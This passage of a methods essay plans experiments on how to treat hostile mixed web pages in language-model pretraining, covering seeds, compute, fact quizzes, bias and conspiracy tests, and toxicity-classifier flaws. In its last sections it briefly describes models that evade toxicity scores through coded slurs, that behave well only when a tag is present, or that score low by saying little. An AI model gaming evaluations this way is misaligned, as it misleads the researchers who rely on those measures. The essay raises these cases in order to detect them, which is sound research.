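Without the extra ordinary text, the discarding model would train on less data, and any drop in its scores might come from that rather than from the missing pages. The masked model reads as many tokens as the others but learns to predict fewer, so the researchers should report both counts. They should also search the ordinary text for the test facts, because the discarding model could learn them there.

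Most facts on real mixed pages would be too rare for a small model to learn, so all six models would score close to zero on them and the quiz would show no difference between them. The researchers could avoid this by inserting invented trials into the pages and varying how many pages mention each one, from one to 256, as Lu and Zhang did with biographies. Some of the trials should also appear in ordinary reports, to test whether discarding mixed pages is harmless when the kept pages cover the same facts.

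Each treatment needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting parameters. Lu and Zhang used six seeds for their main comparisons and eight for smaller effects. They kept the facts and text order the same and compared runs with the same seed. If two treatments are equally good, the chance that the same treatment does better in all six pairs is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five seeds, it is about 6%.

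Results at one model size may not hold at another. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, unfiltered text went from worst to best as models grew and trained for longer. Testing six treatments with six seeds each takes 36 runs. Gaber and colleagues needed 24 processor hours to train a 360-million-parameter model on 7.2 billion tokens, so 36 such runs would take 864 hours. Their seven-billion-parameter model took 12,000 to 15,000 hours. At that size, researchers might compare only the two best treatments with three seeds each, which would take 72,000 to 90,000 hours in total.

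### A quiz from independent sources

Average loss can't replace a quiz that tests whether a model recalls specific facts. Lu and Zhang compared ordinary training with a version that used less precise arithmetic. The final losses on web text differed by only about 2%, but the less precise model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to recall the same facts.

The quiz writers should work from the records used to invent the trials, or from court documents and agency reports for real trials. They should not see the treated pages. If the rewriter supplied the questions, as in the 4chan experiment, the quiz would leave out the facts the rewriter had overlooked.

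Questions should come in several forms, because a model may have learned a fact and still fail to produce it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model trained on facts only as statements got none of them right when the prompt was a list. When 20% of the other facts in training also appeared in question-like forms, its score rose to 74%. A rewriter that turns pages into questions and answers could therefore distort the comparison by raising the score without preserving more facts. To reduce this risk, all six models should get the same short training on unrelated questions before the quiz.

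The results should list facts from clean sentences separately from facts from joined sentences, because sentence deletion is likely to do well on the first kind and badly on the second. Graders should also record each wrong answer. If the rewritten pages give "sixteen years" and the model repeats that figure, the rewriter caused the error. If the model answers "three years" instead, it probably guessed.

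### Tests for bias, conspiracy belief and recognition

To measure bias, researchers can give a model pairs of prompts that differ only in the name of a group, such as "My new neighbours are [group] and they". For each pair, the measure is

gap = P(continuation mentions crime | targeted group) − P(continuation mentions crime | comparison group)

Suppose 60 of 1,000 continuations about the targeted group mention crime, compared with 35 of 1,000 about the comparison group, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. If the gap is 0.5 points for the model trained without the mixed pages, those pages probably account for most of the 2.5-point gap. Some prompts should begin with a neutral court report, because mixed pages may teach a model to follow such reports with a generalisation.

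A test for conspiracy belief could start from *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025), which combined four psychological surveys into 126 statements and had four open-weight models rate their agreement from 1 to 5. Average agreement was 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public, 3.4 for statements that nothing is a coincidence and 2.2 for statements about UFOs.

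The high scores are for vague statements, which people also tend to accept. Agreeing that governments sometimes hide information is reasonable, and it doesn't show that a model believes the press hid a particular trial. The models also moderately agreed with control statements about open-mindedness, so part of the result may reflect a general tendency to agree.

The comparison therefore needs specific claims from the mixed pages, each paired with an opposite such as "News organisations reported the trial". A model that agrees with both versions has no clear belief. The list should also include some proven conspiracies, because a model that rejects every accusation of secrecy would otherwise get a perfect score. Models that have only been pretrained may not follow instructions to use a rating scale, so researchers can instead compare the probability of each claim with that of its opposite.

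The recognition test should use pages from sites that were not in any model's training data. For each event, it would include a mixed page, an ordinary report and an article that quotes the hostile claim to reject it. Researchers could train a simple classifier on each model's activations, as Wang and colleagues did with toxic comments, and measure its precision and recall in detecting the framing. They should also use the four-version burglary test to check for borrowed credibility in models that can follow instructions.

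### Where toxicity scores mislead

Many of the experiments on filtering and rewriting used Perspective API to score toxicity. Its last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers who start a comparison after that will need another classifier and can't compare its scores directly with those from Perspective API. A classifier they can download and keep would at least give the same score to the same text for every treatment.

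Any replacement could have similar weaknesses. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective API rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. It also cites research in which replacing words with well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered a message's toxicity score. A model trained on fringe pages could learn such codes and so appear to improve.

Toxicity scores can also be too high. A model that accurately reports a threat read out in court may score higher than one that politely suggests an ethnic group is prone to crime. The table lists problems a model could have despite a low toxicity score.

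| Problem | Treatment most at risk | Result that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostility in polite language | Span deletion with a toxicity classifier | A large gap between paired prompts |
| False conspiracy claims in neutral language | Rewriting | More agreement with those claims than after discarding |
| Missing facts | Discarding | Lower quiz scores than after keeping |
| Altered facts | Rewriting | Wrong answers that match errors in the rewritten pages |
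| Inability to recognise framing | Discarding | Low recall on mixed pages from new sites |
| Good behaviour only with the right tag | Tagging | More hostile text when the prompt has no tag |
| Distrust of accurate reports on fringe sites | Tagging by site | Rejection of the prison terms even with the agency's report in view |

A model can also get a low score by saying very little about a group. To detect this, researchers should ask harmless questions about the group's food, music or history and compare the length and accuracy of the answers. People should then read a random sample of each model's answers, without knowing which treatment it had, because they may notice a hostile pattern that the tests weren't designed to measure.
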